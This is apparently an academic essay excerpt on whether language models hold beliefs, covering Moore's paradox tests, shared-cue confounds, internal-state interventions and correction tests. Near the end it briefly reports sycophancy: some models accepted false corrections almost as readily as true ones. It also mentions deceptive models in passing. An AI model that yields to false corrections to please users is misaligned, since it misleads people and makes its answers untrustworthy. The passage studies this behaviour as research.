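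Language models' handling of Moore's paradox shows how much they can do with knowledge of text. Zheng and colleagues tested 12 models, which largely recognised that the paradoxical sentences were odd. With reasoning switched on, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when a character was only reading the sentence aloud from a worksheet, so the models weren't reacting to the wording alone. But when asked which sentences a speaker could say in each state of mind, and separately which states of mind could lie behind each sentence, the models gave answers that didn't match. Their reasoning suggested that they were recalling a rule about the paradox, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases. A model might similarly know, as a rule recalled from text, that people should act on what they say.

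A model can also predict its own behavior correctly from general knowledge of how AI systems behave, so comparisons with other models matter.

Agreement can also come from cues that both prompts share. Suppose the words "chest pain" in a patient's description raise the probability of heart disease that a model reports and, separately, make the model more likely to diagnose it. The reported probability and the diagnosis will then tend to agree, even if neither influences the other. Using separate sessions doesn't remove the shared cue, because the description appears in both. Such cues could also explain why showing models their own probabilities changed their choices in the diagnosis tasks.

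Defenders of model beliefs can reply that people also learn such pairings. Children take umbrellas because adults do, and few people have tested for themselves whether wet clothes are unpleasant. Learning a pairing this way doesn't rule out a belief behind it. The test is whether the person can use the information flexibly, for instance by leaving the umbrella at home when she wants to get wet.

The way people learn something can still make a difference that ordinary tests miss. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which some people received a shock after seeing a certain face, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted equally to the face when they could see it. When it flashed by too quickly to notice, those who had only been told about the shock did not react.

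Heyes and Dickinson's advice about animals also applies to language models. Evolution has fitted animals to their natural surroundings, so unthinking behaviour looks rational there, and only unusual arrangements can expose it. For a language model, the equivalent of natural surroundings is the situations that its training text covers well. Agreement between a model's words and actions is therefore weak evidence of belief in a familiar case, such as taking an umbrella when it rains, and much better evidence under odd rules that nobody has written about.

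### What further evidence would count

A researcher could look for a common cause of an agent's reports and actions by changing the model's internal state while leaving its prompt alone. The imaginary agent from the diagnosis example diagnosed an illness in 35% of patients when it put the risk at 30%, and in 49% when it put the risk at 60%. If an intervention raises its reports from 30% to 60% and its diagnoses rise from 35% to 49%, the two very likely share a source. Shared cues couldn't explain the joint change, because the prompt would be identical. If the diagnoses stay at 35%, the reports and diagnoses don't share a source.

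Agreement between words and actions would satisfy Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement and, on Dennett's view, would let a single attributed belief predict both. Existing evidence is mixed. Training on varied documents changed both what models said and what they did, at least for plausible facts. But when Xu and colleagues trained models only on answers to abstract questions, or only on choices in concrete situations, the other mostly did not change.

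Giving a model new goals would help to rule out learned pairings. Researchers could ask the model with the false cake temperature to help ruin a rival's cake without changing the ingredients. If it believes that 450°F is the right setting, it should recommend a different one, whereas a model that has only learned to write 450 whenever cakes come up will recommend 450 again. Herrmann and Levinstein make the underlying point that honest and deceptive models would both do better with true beliefs but would act on them very differently. The same experiment could vary the character the model plays, which would address Shanahan's view.

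How a model responds to correction bears on Hofweber and colleagues' worry, since a state that aims at truth should change in every context when there is good evidence against it. If a reliable source corrects the cake temperature, the model's oven code and safety advice should change too, without separate corrections. A sycophantic model will accept any correction, so researchers need to offer false corrections as well as true ones and compare the results. Pal and colleagues ran a rough version of this test when they challenged their models' answers, and some models gave up wrong answers only slightly more readily than right ones.

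Someone who thinks that belief requires conscious experience could accept every result and still say that the model only behaves as a believer would.
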